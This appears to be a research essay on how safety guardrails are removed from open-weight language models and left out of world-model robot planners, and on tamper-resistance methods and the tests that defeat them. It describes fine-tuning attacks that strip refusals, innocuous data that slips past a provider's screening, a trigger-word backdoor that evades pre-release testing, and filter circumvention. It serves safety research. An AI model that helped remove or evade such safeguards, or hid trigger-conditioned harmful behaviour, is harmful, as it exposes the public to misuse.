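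This loss is much smaller than what an attacker can cause. Even after the Alpaca training, Llama 2-Chat gave answers with the worst grade to fewer than one in five of the harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues saw the same difference in a newer Llama model with 8 billion weights. Its average harm score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. The 0.35 figure is pessimistic because it comes from the worst of 40 settings, which a careful user would not look for.

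Accidental loss of safety training affects far more people than deliberate removal, because it can happen to anyone who adapts a model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who turns a safety-trained model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original training and does not retest the model's safety. Dombrowski and colleagues add that such a developer may publish the adapted model, which people with worse intentions can then use.

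In Project Tapestry's September trial, cultural fine-tuning hardly changed a model's open-ended behaviour, but refusals seem more fragile. A partner that fine-tunes the shared base model for its own language could weaken its refusals without noticing.

Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data can partly preserve a model's safety training. When Qi and colleagues added such examples to the Alpaca data, the share of the worst answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 20%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. People who adapt a model in good faith can do this and test the result before they publish it, and most would presumably want to, but it doesn't stop people who want to remove the refusals.

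### What a model can do once it stops refusing

Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge, so a model that lacks the information needed to make a weapon still can't provide it afterward. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the journal CTC Sentinel about terrorist use of AI, similarly distinguishes between a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, and its guardrails, which determine how much of that help it will give.

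Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a rough measure:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × share of knowledge questions it answers correctly

The *safety gap* is the difference between this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards. Suppose that removal raises compliance from 5% to 95%. A large model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly goes from 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, a gap of 0.72. A small model that answers 30% correctly goes from 0.015 to 0.285, a gap of 0.27. Compliance rises by the same amount in both models, but the small model's gap is smaller because it answers fewer questions correctly.

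The researchers found this pattern when they measured Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap widened as the models got larger. The measure somewhat overstates the ability of weak models, because every question has four possible answers and a model that complies with everything and guesses at random scores about 0.25. A correct multiple-choice answer also doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

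*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing it in August 2025. Besides making the model comply with harmful requests, OpenAI trained it to be better at hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to biological threats. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the level at which the company's safety policy treats a capability as seriously dangerous. The modified gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

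OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached High capability in biology, chemistry or computer security. It also argues that anyone who releases a model openly should test what others could feasibly turn it into. This rule is sensible because tests of the intact model reveal little about the risk of releasing it if refusals are so easy to remove.

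The gpt-oss result is the best evidence that removing guardrails need not lead to catastrophe, and it supports LeCun's view that people exaggerate the danger of language models. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result depends on the model's limited abilities. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues also thought the risk of misuse from models at the time was limited, but they expected later models to have much more dangerous abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. If one does, the low cost of removing its guardrails will matter much more than it did for gpt-oss.

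A model far below OpenAI's High level can cause lesser harms. In the tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code to steal credit card details.

For some of these harms, guardrails did not provide much protection even when intact, though removing them still made a large difference. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a test of how AI models respond to requests for help with attacks. According to the summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), the organisation put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models, and about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models without their safety controls complied with almost every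 request. Tech Against Terrorism would rather intervene in how people distribute and evaluate open models than ban them.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

One of the two models that Qi and colleagues modified, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was closed. They never had its weights. They uploaded their examples to OpenAI, which fine-tuned the model on its own servers and gave them access to the result. If safety training is just as fragile in a closed model, it may seem unfair to count that fragility against open release.

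In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open models, as LeCun does, as one of the few ways for poorer countries to have AI of their own. He accepts the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. But he points out that the same risk applies to every model that customers may fine-tune, which in his view includes most commercial ones. Restricting open weights would therefore address one route to a modified model without making safeguards any harder to remove.

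*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) replies briefly that the problem is not exclusive to open weights, but is "far cheaper and irreversible ...". The claim about price is doubtful. Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than 20 cents, while Lermen and colleagues budgeted up to $200 for an open model. The experiments are not strictly comparable, since the open model was very large and the budget included making the training examples, but money was evidently no obstacle in either case.

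A provider has more chances to stop the modification, but none is reliable. It can screen the data that customers upload, as OpenAI did in 2023, but none of the harmful examples triggered OpenAI's checks. A stricter screen would have worked better, because GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples in the largest set as harmful. The researchers then wrote ten examples with no toxic content, which passed every screen they tried. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to 87.3% of the harmful requests.

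The provider can also insist on adding its own safety examples to the customer's data. When the researchers added 100 of these to the 100 harmful ones, the share of the worst answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Or the provider can test the finished model before the customer may use it, but this might fail too. The researchers made a version that gave such answers to only 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the request contained words they had chosen beforehand.

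The claim about irreversibility is much stronger. A customer who gets a modified model past all these checks still has to use it on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor it and shut it down. The customer doesn't have the model file, so they can't pass it to anyone else. The provider may also decide not to offer fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results of their 2023 experiment before publishing them, so that it could change its service for every customer at once. Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Websites that host open models can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere.

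A closed model keeps this advantage only as long as its weights stay secret. Anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards as easily as from an open model, and the provider can neither monitor the model's use nor intervene. According to the same report, no confirmed public case of such a theft was known as of December 2025, but it was doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

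Gomes is therefore right that closing a model does not make its safety training harder to remove. OpenAI's control over the servers protects the public from a modified copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. LeCun cannot rely on that protection for open models, because he wants them open so that no company has that kind of control.

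## Published architectures: building the system without the guardrail

The researchers who undid safety training all started from a finished model that refused harmful requests. Someone who builds a system from a published architecture can leave the guardrail out. This is *omission*, whereas *removal* means disabling a guardrail that the developer included in a released model.

Making a guardrail hard to remove from the developer's model file doesn't stop someone from building the system without it, because the builder never uses that file. But training a new model may take a research team months, whereas Financial Times journalists needed less than ten minutes to strip the guardrails from a finished one. How much protection the extra work provides depends on how much the developer has published.

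### Starting from a paper, from code or from weights

V-JEPA 2, a world model Meta published in 2025, gives an idea of the costs. It is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun favours. A JEPA turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and learns to predict representations instead of pixels. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

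In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a system in two stages. They first trained an encoder with a billion weights to represent what happens in more than a million hours of video. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million weights, on 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict the effects of the arm's movements. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, both now at AMI Labs, were co-authors.

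Someone who has only the paper must repeat both stages. Data is not a major obstacle, because the researchers used public video so that others could reproduce their results. They estimated that training the encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take one graphics processor about 60 years. Saving those clips for the end of training cut that by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. At $2 an hour to rent the processor, the computing would cost about $125,000, not counting salaries and failed attempts. The builders must also be able to write and debug the training software themselves.

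Builders who have the developer's code can skip most of the programming but still have to pay for the computing. Meta published the code for V-JEPA 2, and AMI Labs plans to prioritise open-source code releases, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (2026).

Builders who start with the trained encoder can skip the most expensive stage. They need only the robot video, which comes from a public collection, and enough computing power to train the smaller network. The finished system can plan each movement in 16 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. A small robotics laboratory could probably manage all of this.

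Assran and colleagues did this with Cosmos, a video-generation model whose weights NVIDIA had released. They fine-tuned it on the robot data, gave it a planning objective and used it to control the arm, which to their knowledge nobody had reported doing before. The arm reached its target in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and put it in the right place, and planning each movement took four minutes. Although the planner performed poorly, Assran and colleagues had set its objective without any input from NVIDIA.

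### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

A developer can publish some parts of its work and keep others private. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, assessed the parts separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He was considering AI that might one day surpass human intelligence.

Bostrom worries most about openness in science and source code. In the near term it spreads useful technology, and he expects the effects to be good on the whole. In the long term it brings competitors closer together, because they all have the same algorithms and differ only in their data and computing power. A developer with a small lead could then lose it by pausing for six months to finish a control mechanism, or by adopting one that makes the system less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If enough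 competitors are close behind, at least one of them will probably choose the unsafe version.

Openness about safety techniques seems to him "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race. He generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance, because it favours projects whose goals many people share. Competitors who expect to benefit from another project's success also have less reason to cut corners in order to beat it.

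Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers publish freely now and stop once the technology becomes dangerous. Much of what they publish early would have spread by then anyway, so early openness adds little risk. But a developer who can stop publishing at any time has made no credible commitment to share the benefits. The compromise therefore does little for LeCun, who wants openness so that no company can keep the most powerful systems to itself.

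In Bostrom's terms, LeCun's plan to share guardrail objectives is openness about safety techniques, and publishing the planner is openness about science and code. LeCun wants to share both, but if the guardrail is a separate module, a developer can share it and keep the planner private. Other groups could then add the guardrail to their own systems, and nobody would gain a new planner to run without it. Sharing the guardrail still has a drawback. Bostrom points out that systems that use the same code may all have the same flaw in their controls.

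### What became of Stable Diffusion's filter

Stability AI openly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its guardrail was a separate component, a safety filter that checked each image after the model produced it and blocked explicit ones.

In principle, anyone can inspect a guardrail that is a separate component. But according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), the developers of that filter had obscured how it worked and documented it poorly. Researchers had the filter on their own computers, so they could reverse-engineer it to find out what it blocked, though a page of documentation would have made this unnecessary. They found that it looked for sexual content and ignored violence and gore.

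People also had ordinary reasons to leave the filter out. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) studied how to keep image generators from producing inappropriate pictures, yet did not use the built-in filter because it blocked too many harmless ones. Schramowski considered the filter good enough for warning users or hiding doubtful images, but not for detailed image editing.

Other developers have kept the filter or tried to improve it. *DiffGuard* (2024) reports that the open Stable Diffusion models on the Hugging Face website came with filters, and proposes a better one that works on text. The online guide *Safety checker* notes that a separate checker requires few resources and that its developer can update it quickly, which makes it particularly effective when users can reach the model only through the company's servers. A checker on a user's own computer works only if the user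 chooses to run it.

Stability AI has also tried to keep unwanted content out of the model itself. The company says in *Stable Safety* that it removes unsafe images from the training data of the versions it develops alone. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released later in 2022, could no longer produce explicit images, according to Artnet News, and users protested.

Some of them also complained that the new version no longer imitated certain artists, and suspected that Stability AI had restricted those names or removed the artists' work from the data. Artnet News listed such imitation among the things the update prohibited. But in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, explained that it had done neither. It had replaced the component that interprets the user's text, and the new one responded differently to artists' names.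 When a limit is in the weights, outsiders can easily mistake a side effect for a guardrail, and presumably the reverse.

Artnet News expected other people to release versions without the restrictions soon. They would have to train the model further on the missing kinds of image, which takes more work than leaving out a filter, but only one person has to do it.

### V-JEPA 2 and its relatives

Stable Diffusion only makes pictures. V-JEPA 2 is closer to LeCun's proposal because it chooses actions by minimising a cost over predicted outcomes. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on the far side of a table, and the system looks for the movements with the lowest

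cost = distance between the predicted representation after the movements and the representation of the goal picture

The system tries 800 sequences of movements, keeps the best, and samples new sequences around those. It does this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the first movement, and the system plans again. Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. Over ten trials in each, the arm put a cup in the right place 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time.

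This cost contains no guardrail term. If someone's hand lies between the cup and its destination, the formula rates a path through the hand no worse than a path around it, provided both lead to the same final picture. Assran and colleagues did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but for accuracy rather than safety. Larger movements were unlike most of those in the training data, so the model might not predict them well.

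The researchers were testing a world model on a laboratory arm, and they would have learned little about its predictions by adding a guardrail. Later research designs in the same family also leave the guardrail out. In 2026, LeCun and four colleagues published LeWorldModel, a smaller JEPA that learns directly from images and actions. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes LeWorldModel's training objective as having two parts. One makes the model predict the next representation, and the other keeps the representations spread out, so that the model cannot succeed by giving every image the same numbers. Like many similar planners, LeWorldModel ranks plans by how close they come to the goal.

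*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes the planning cost of some JEPA planners as a goal cost plus a weighted uncertainty cost. The uncertainty cost steers the planner away from actions whose results it cannot predict, which may prevent some accidents, but it does not penalize a plan for injuring someone when the planner can predict the injury with confidence.

Anyone who follows these designs faithfully gets a planner without a guardrail. For now, a builder who wants a guardrail has to add it.

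### A guardrail added afterwards

Some researchers have begun to do this. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWorldModel on overhead images of simulated parking, for a car and for a tractor with a trailer. They then froze the model and trained two more networks. One converts the predicted representations into positions and angles, and the other marks the parts of the current image that the vehicle must not enter.

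Because the predictions can be wrong, the researchers measured the errors on 1,000 examples held out of training. From these they calculated a margin around each predicted path that should contain the true path at least 95% of the time. A shield then checks the plan step by step, accepting a step only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards from anywhere within the margin. At the first step that fails, it falls back on the last safe stop it found.

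The researchers also ran the system without the margins and without the shield, which directly tests the effect of omitting them. For comparison, they built a simpler LeWorldModel planner that adds a large penalty to any plan in which it predicts a collision. Each version made 96 attempts at each task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the vehicle parked correctly with no violation along the way.

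| Version | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car in a photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with margins | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Simpler planner with a penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

With the full shield, the vehicle had no violations in 288 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, the tractor and trailer hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed in 34.4% of attempts. Omitting this guardrail would save a builder some work but make the vehicle worse at parking.

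The shield's benefit depends partly on counting any attempt with a violation as a failure, even if the trailer ends up in its bay. The tractor and trailer failed harmlessly in about 18% of attempts with the shield and about 5% without it. The shield turned many accidents into successful parking, but it also made the vehicle give up or stop in the wrong place more often, so an owner who did not mind scraping other vehicles might prefer to leave it out.

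The simpler planner is the closest of the four to LeCun's published equations, in which guardrails are penalties. It had violations in 12.5% to 41.7% of attempts, depending on the task. The penalty may not be the only reason for these poor results, because the planner also relied on a network that predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle. Kim and colleagues point out that this prediction may be wrong, and that a finite penalty guarantees nothing even if the prediction is correct.

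Even the full shield's guarantee is narrow. It covers errors in predicting the vehicle's motion but not mistakes in marking the obstacles. It also assumes that the obstacles stay still, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes two other ways to make this kind of planner safer. One is a filter that overrides unsafe actions after the system has planned them. The other is a term in the planning objective that favours plans close to states known to be collision-free. This term is a guardrail objective in LeCun's sense, or close to one. Like the shield, both are additions to a planner that can run without them.

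### Does the record of language models carry over?

Planners will probably lose their guardrails at least as easily as language models have lost their refusals. A language model's abilities and refusals share weights, yet people found an easy way to remove the refusals and keep the abilities. V-JEPA 2's abilities come entirely from its world model, which learned without rewards or any description of a task. Changing the planner's cost function should therefore leave those abilities intact, as it did for the warehouse robot.

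Today's planners can do much less than a language model. Someone who removes Llama's refusals immediately has an assistant with wide knowledge, while someone who builds a LeWorldModel without the guardrail has a system for only one task and needs data and usually a machine for it. When Kim and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a picture of the goal and used its original planning method, it succeeded in at least 96.9% of attempts over about a metre, but in no more than 20.8% over four metres. They also fine-tuned GR00T, NVIDIA's 3-billion-weight robot model, which parked the car in only 15.6% of new situations.

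The difference in ability will shrink if LeCun's research programme succeeds, but the structural difference will remain as long as developers keep the guardrail in a separate module. I expect the guardrail will still be easy to remove from capable planners, although the harm from current ones is limited.

LeCun could reply that a separate module is easier to inspect, which matters a great deal to everyone who wants the guardrail to work. But the module's input also has to make sense, and according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a JEPA's predictions are opaque to any component that has not learned to interpret them. The parking shield avoids this problem by translating the predictions into positions, but the translator is another learned network that somebody has to test.

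A representation may also lack the information the guardrail needs. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a JEPA which learns by predicting single images cannot represent how fast something is moving at a given instant, because a single image does not show speed. The researchers confirmed this on released models. A guardrail against moving quickly near people could not work if it read only such representations. The researchers fixed the problem by representing position and motion separately.

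A guardrail spread through the weights has no single obvious place where someone could switch it off. However, Qi, Lermen and their colleagues removed most of Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning it on new examples, without needing to find where the refusals were. The disadvantage for honest users is more certain, because they cannot check such a guardrail by reading it and have to test the system's behaviour in as many situations as they can.

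A separate guardrail seems the better choice for open release unless someone finds a way to make entangled guardrails much harder to remove. It gives only a little less protection against people who want to remove it, and it lets everyone else see more of the system they have.

### Who would keep the guardrail?

Suppose a company publishes the complete design of a delivery robot, including a guardrail in the form of a separate penalty for passing too close to people. A courier firm builds the robot. It makes 100 deliveries a day with the guardrail and 110 without it, because it takes fewer detours. Each delivery earns $20, so leaving the guardrail out brings in an extra $200 a day. But without it, one delivery in 1,000 ends in an accident that costs the firm $5,000, and the guardrail would prevent all of these. The expected loss is 110 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $550 a day, which is more than the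 extra $200, so the firm keeps the guardrail.

If the firm has to pay only $1,000 of each accident and the victims bear the rest, its own expected loss falls to $110, and it earns more without the guardrail. A builder who thinks only of profit will keep a guardrail if

performance cost < expected harm that the builder has to pay for

Strict liability for accidents would make the firm pay the full $5,000 and give it a reason to keep the guardrail. Better engineering could also give it a reason by shortening the detours. Neither would influence someone who wants to run people over, since that person would leave the guardrail out even if keeping it cost nothing.

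Real guardrails differ widely in how much they reduce performance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, reports that in the Safety Gym simulations, learning systems without safety constraints earned high rewards while violating the safety limits. But it describes SafeVLA, a robot model whose developers reported fewer safety problems and no drop in task success.

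Researchers have found similar differences in guardrails that predict the effects of a language model's actions before it takes them. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for models that operate a computer. It scored best on safety in a comparison with other guardrails and was about as fast as one of its main rivals, but it processed more text than the simpler methods. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that protection varied with the model and the setting, and could come with fewer completed tasks and much higher running costs. Builders have quite a strong reason to omit a guardrail that is slow, expensive and not clearly effective, but little reason to omit one like SafeVLA's.

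If the robot's designers train a single network to predict both what will happen and whether anyone will get hurt, a firm that downloads the trained weights also gets the guardrail. It will probably keep it, if only because removing it takes effort. A firm that builds the system from the paper has to train the guardrail itself, which means paying for examples labelled to show which outcomes are harmful, because ordinary video has no such labels. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that monitors language-model agents, is trained in a similar way. Its world model first learns how situations develop, and only then trains on examples labelled for risk. A builder short of money could stop after the first stage, perhaps intending to complete the second later.

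Learning about harm might improve the network's other predictions. To predict an injury, it has to learn how people move and what they are likely to do next, which also helps a delivery robot find its way through a crowd. In that case, even a selfish firm would pay for the labels. An attacker might pay for them too, and could use the same knowledge to injure people.

The last case is a guardrail that the robot cannot work without, so everyone would keep it, including attackers. The limit on V-JEPA 2's movements comes close to this, because the arm needs reliable predictions and the model is less likely to make them for large movements. The limit also happens to prevent long, sudden swings, but an arm that moves 13 centimetres at a time can still push a pan of hot oil off a stove. A guardrail of this kind prevents only the harms that would also spoil the task. It would prevent most collisions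 by a parking vehicle, but it would not stop a system from planning a crime on request, because there the harm comes from doing the task successfully.

Designers could try to create the dependence on purpose, by training a world model that predicts badly whenever the guardrail is missing. If this works, it might protect the weights they release. But it would not stop someone with the paper and enough computing power from training the same world model without the dependence. If the dependence also makes the system slower or less accurate, the version without it would be less safe but more useful, and the competitors Bostrom describes would have a reason to build it.

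## Making guardrails resistant to modification

Some researchers have tried to build this kind of dependence into language models by training them so that removing the safeguard also makes the model useless for the harmful task. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model still lacks it if someone removes the refusals. Both approaches aim at *tamper resistance*.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

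Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in an open model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Open models therefore need a rating for how much fine-tuning their safeguards can withstand. Testers rate safes in a similar way, by how long they hold out, because a burglar with enough time can open any safe. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

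Let θ stand for the weights a developer releases and m for a change that somebody makes to them. H measures how well the changed model performs a harmful task, and A measures its general ability. Tamper resistance is then

R(θ) = the minimum of cost(m), over all m with H(m(θ)) ≥ h and A(m(θ)) ≥ a

R is the smallest amount of resources needed to modify the model so that its harmful performance rises to at least h while its general ability stays at or above a. The second condition excludes modifications that ruin the model. TamperBench set a at nine-tenths of the model's original score.

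Removing a guardrail can take computing, data and skilled work, but researchers usually measure the effort by counting fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Steps are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of expense because a step costs far more on a large model than on a small one.

R is hard to measure because it covers all possible modifications, and a tester can try only some of them. A successful attack shows that R is no higher than what that attack cost, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different one would succeed. Testers can learn more from each attempt with *TamperTest* (2026), a framework that tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, instead of only before and after, and summarises the run in one figure.

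### The cheapest substitute

An attacker doesn't have to modify the guarded model at all. They can train an equally capable model without the guardrail, at a cost of T, or get hold of another model that can do the same things, at a cost of U, which includes removing any guardrail it has. The least they have to pay is therefore

attacker's cost = the smallest of R, T and U

The figures in this table are invented.

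| Case | Removing the guardrail (R) | Training anew (T) | Using another model (U) | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | $200 | $5 million | none exists | $200 |
| Resistant guardrail | $1 million | $5 million | none exists | $1 million |
| Extremely resistant guardrail | $20 million | $5 million | none exists | $5 million |
| Resistant guardrail, weakly guarded rival | $1 million | $5 million | $200 | $200 |

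In the third case, three-quarters of the guardrail's strength is wasted, because the attacker would rather train a new model than remove the guardrail. In the fourth, another developer's carelessness makes the first developer's work useless. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about restricting access to models, since malicious people can use an equally capable model if even one is open.

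Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. A guardrail that resists modification can therefore make a difference only on a model that can do something these models cannot, and only until a less careful developer releases an equally capable model without such a guardrail.

Training a new model also gets cheaper over time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that better hardware cuts the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of about 1.4 a year and better algorithms by another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 4.2. The essay applies these rates to Evo 2, a model trained on genomes at an estimated cost of $10 million. After three years, a similar model would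 cost about $3.6 million if only hardware improved, and about $135,000 if algorithms improved too. The author warns that progress in algorithms comes in jumps and may not continue at that pace. But at either rate, even a perfect guardrail would only help until others could afford to train a similar model without it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Henderson and colleagues wanted to make a released model so unhelpful for a chosen harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They expressed the advantage that a released model gives the attacker as

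computing saved = C(random weights, p) − C(released weights, p)

C is the computing needed to reach performance p on the harmful task. An ordinary open model saves the attacker a great deal of computing. A perfect *self-destructing model* would save none on the harmful task but as much as an ordinary model on legitimate tasks. R would then equal T, its highest useful value.

Their experiment measured the saving in data rather than computing. They used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The legitimate task was to recognise each person's profession, and the harmful one was to recognise the person's gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to identify members of a minority. They first replaced all pronouns with "they", because with the original pronouns left in, even an untrained network learned to tell gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.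 With so easy a task, the pretrained model had hardly any advantage to lose, so no self-destructing model could protect against it.

The training had an inner level, where a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model for the harmful task, and an outer level, where the program adjusted the original weights to worsen the attacker's result while keeping the model good at recognising professions. The researchers then attacked the model themselves, and the best of their 50 fine-tuning trials did about as well as fine-tuning an untrained network. An older method, which removed gender information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, did not resist the attack.

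This was a demonstration on a toy problem, and the method requires the developer to know the harmful task beforehand and have data for it. Two years later, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, in a method they call TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first suppressed the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with an ordinary method, then looked for weights θ that minimise

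λ₁ × average of L_harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge. The average is taken over different simulated attackers. L_harm is low if the model is still useless for the dangerous subject after the attack. L_keep is low if the released model still handles ordinary text well and processes it internally much as before. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts, like the weights in LeCun's planning rule.

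The choice of L_harm mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text worked better. With enough training, this thwarted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

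They tested the result with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column shows accuracy on general knowledge outside the subject, without and with TAR.

| Subject | WMDP without TAR | WMDP with TAR | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge |
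|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Four other methods of suppressing the biology knowledge left the model at 61% to 66% after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. But the after-attack column shows an average, and R depends on the cheapest attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning.

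TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. The protected model also scored lower on a test of conversation, at 6.3 compared with 8.1 without TAR.

### The durability test

Xiangyu Qi, who had led one of the 2023 studies on undoing safety training, then examined TAR with a new team that included Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. Because fine-tuning results vary by chance, they reran three of TAR's own tests five times each on the version protected against biology questions. Some runs failed to recover the knowledge, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but the best run of each test brought accuracy back above 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model.

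An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A guardrail that withstands most attempts can therefore add little to an attacker's costs beyond a few extra runs.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in RepNoise, another method for protecting refusals. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. In repeated runs at two of the developers' settings, the most harmful result was almost as bad as that of an unprotected model. Small changes to the attacks made them work more consistently against both methods.

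The protected model also did worse than TAR's own figures suggest, and few people would choose to download it. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and on programming from 55% to 21%. It often answered harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense. It also helped more often with other kinds of harm. The share of harmful answers to the prohibited requests from the 2023 experiments rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

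According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds. The lower figure agrees with *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which notes that developers of such methods often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but that independent tests have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Casper, that paper's first author, put the figure at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" in November 2025. TamperBench found no better result in 2026.

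Qi and colleagues don't dismiss these methods. A guardrail that a determined attacker can remove could still survive harmless fine-tuning, which would help the tutor's developer or the Tapestry partner who would otherwise lose the refusals by accident. The researchers ask developers to say which modifications a guardrail is meant to withstand.

### The modifier moves last

The developer has to choose the weights before knowing which attack will come, while the attacker can study the released weights for as long as they like and needs only one method that works. When an attack broke an intermediate version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to their tests and improved the method. They think that others could patch the remaining weaknesses the same way, but this works only before the weights are released.

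In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month.

After a release, R can only fall, because it is a minimum over possible modifications and every newly discovered attack works on all the copies already released. Computing also gets cheaper, and AI systems that are good at engineering can make the modifications for people who lack the skill. A developer who wants a guardrail to last three years therefore has to make it strong enough to resist the attackers it will face by then.

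An attacker may also bypass guardrails without changing the model's weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model has only been trained to withhold, but an attacker has to teach a model anything it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

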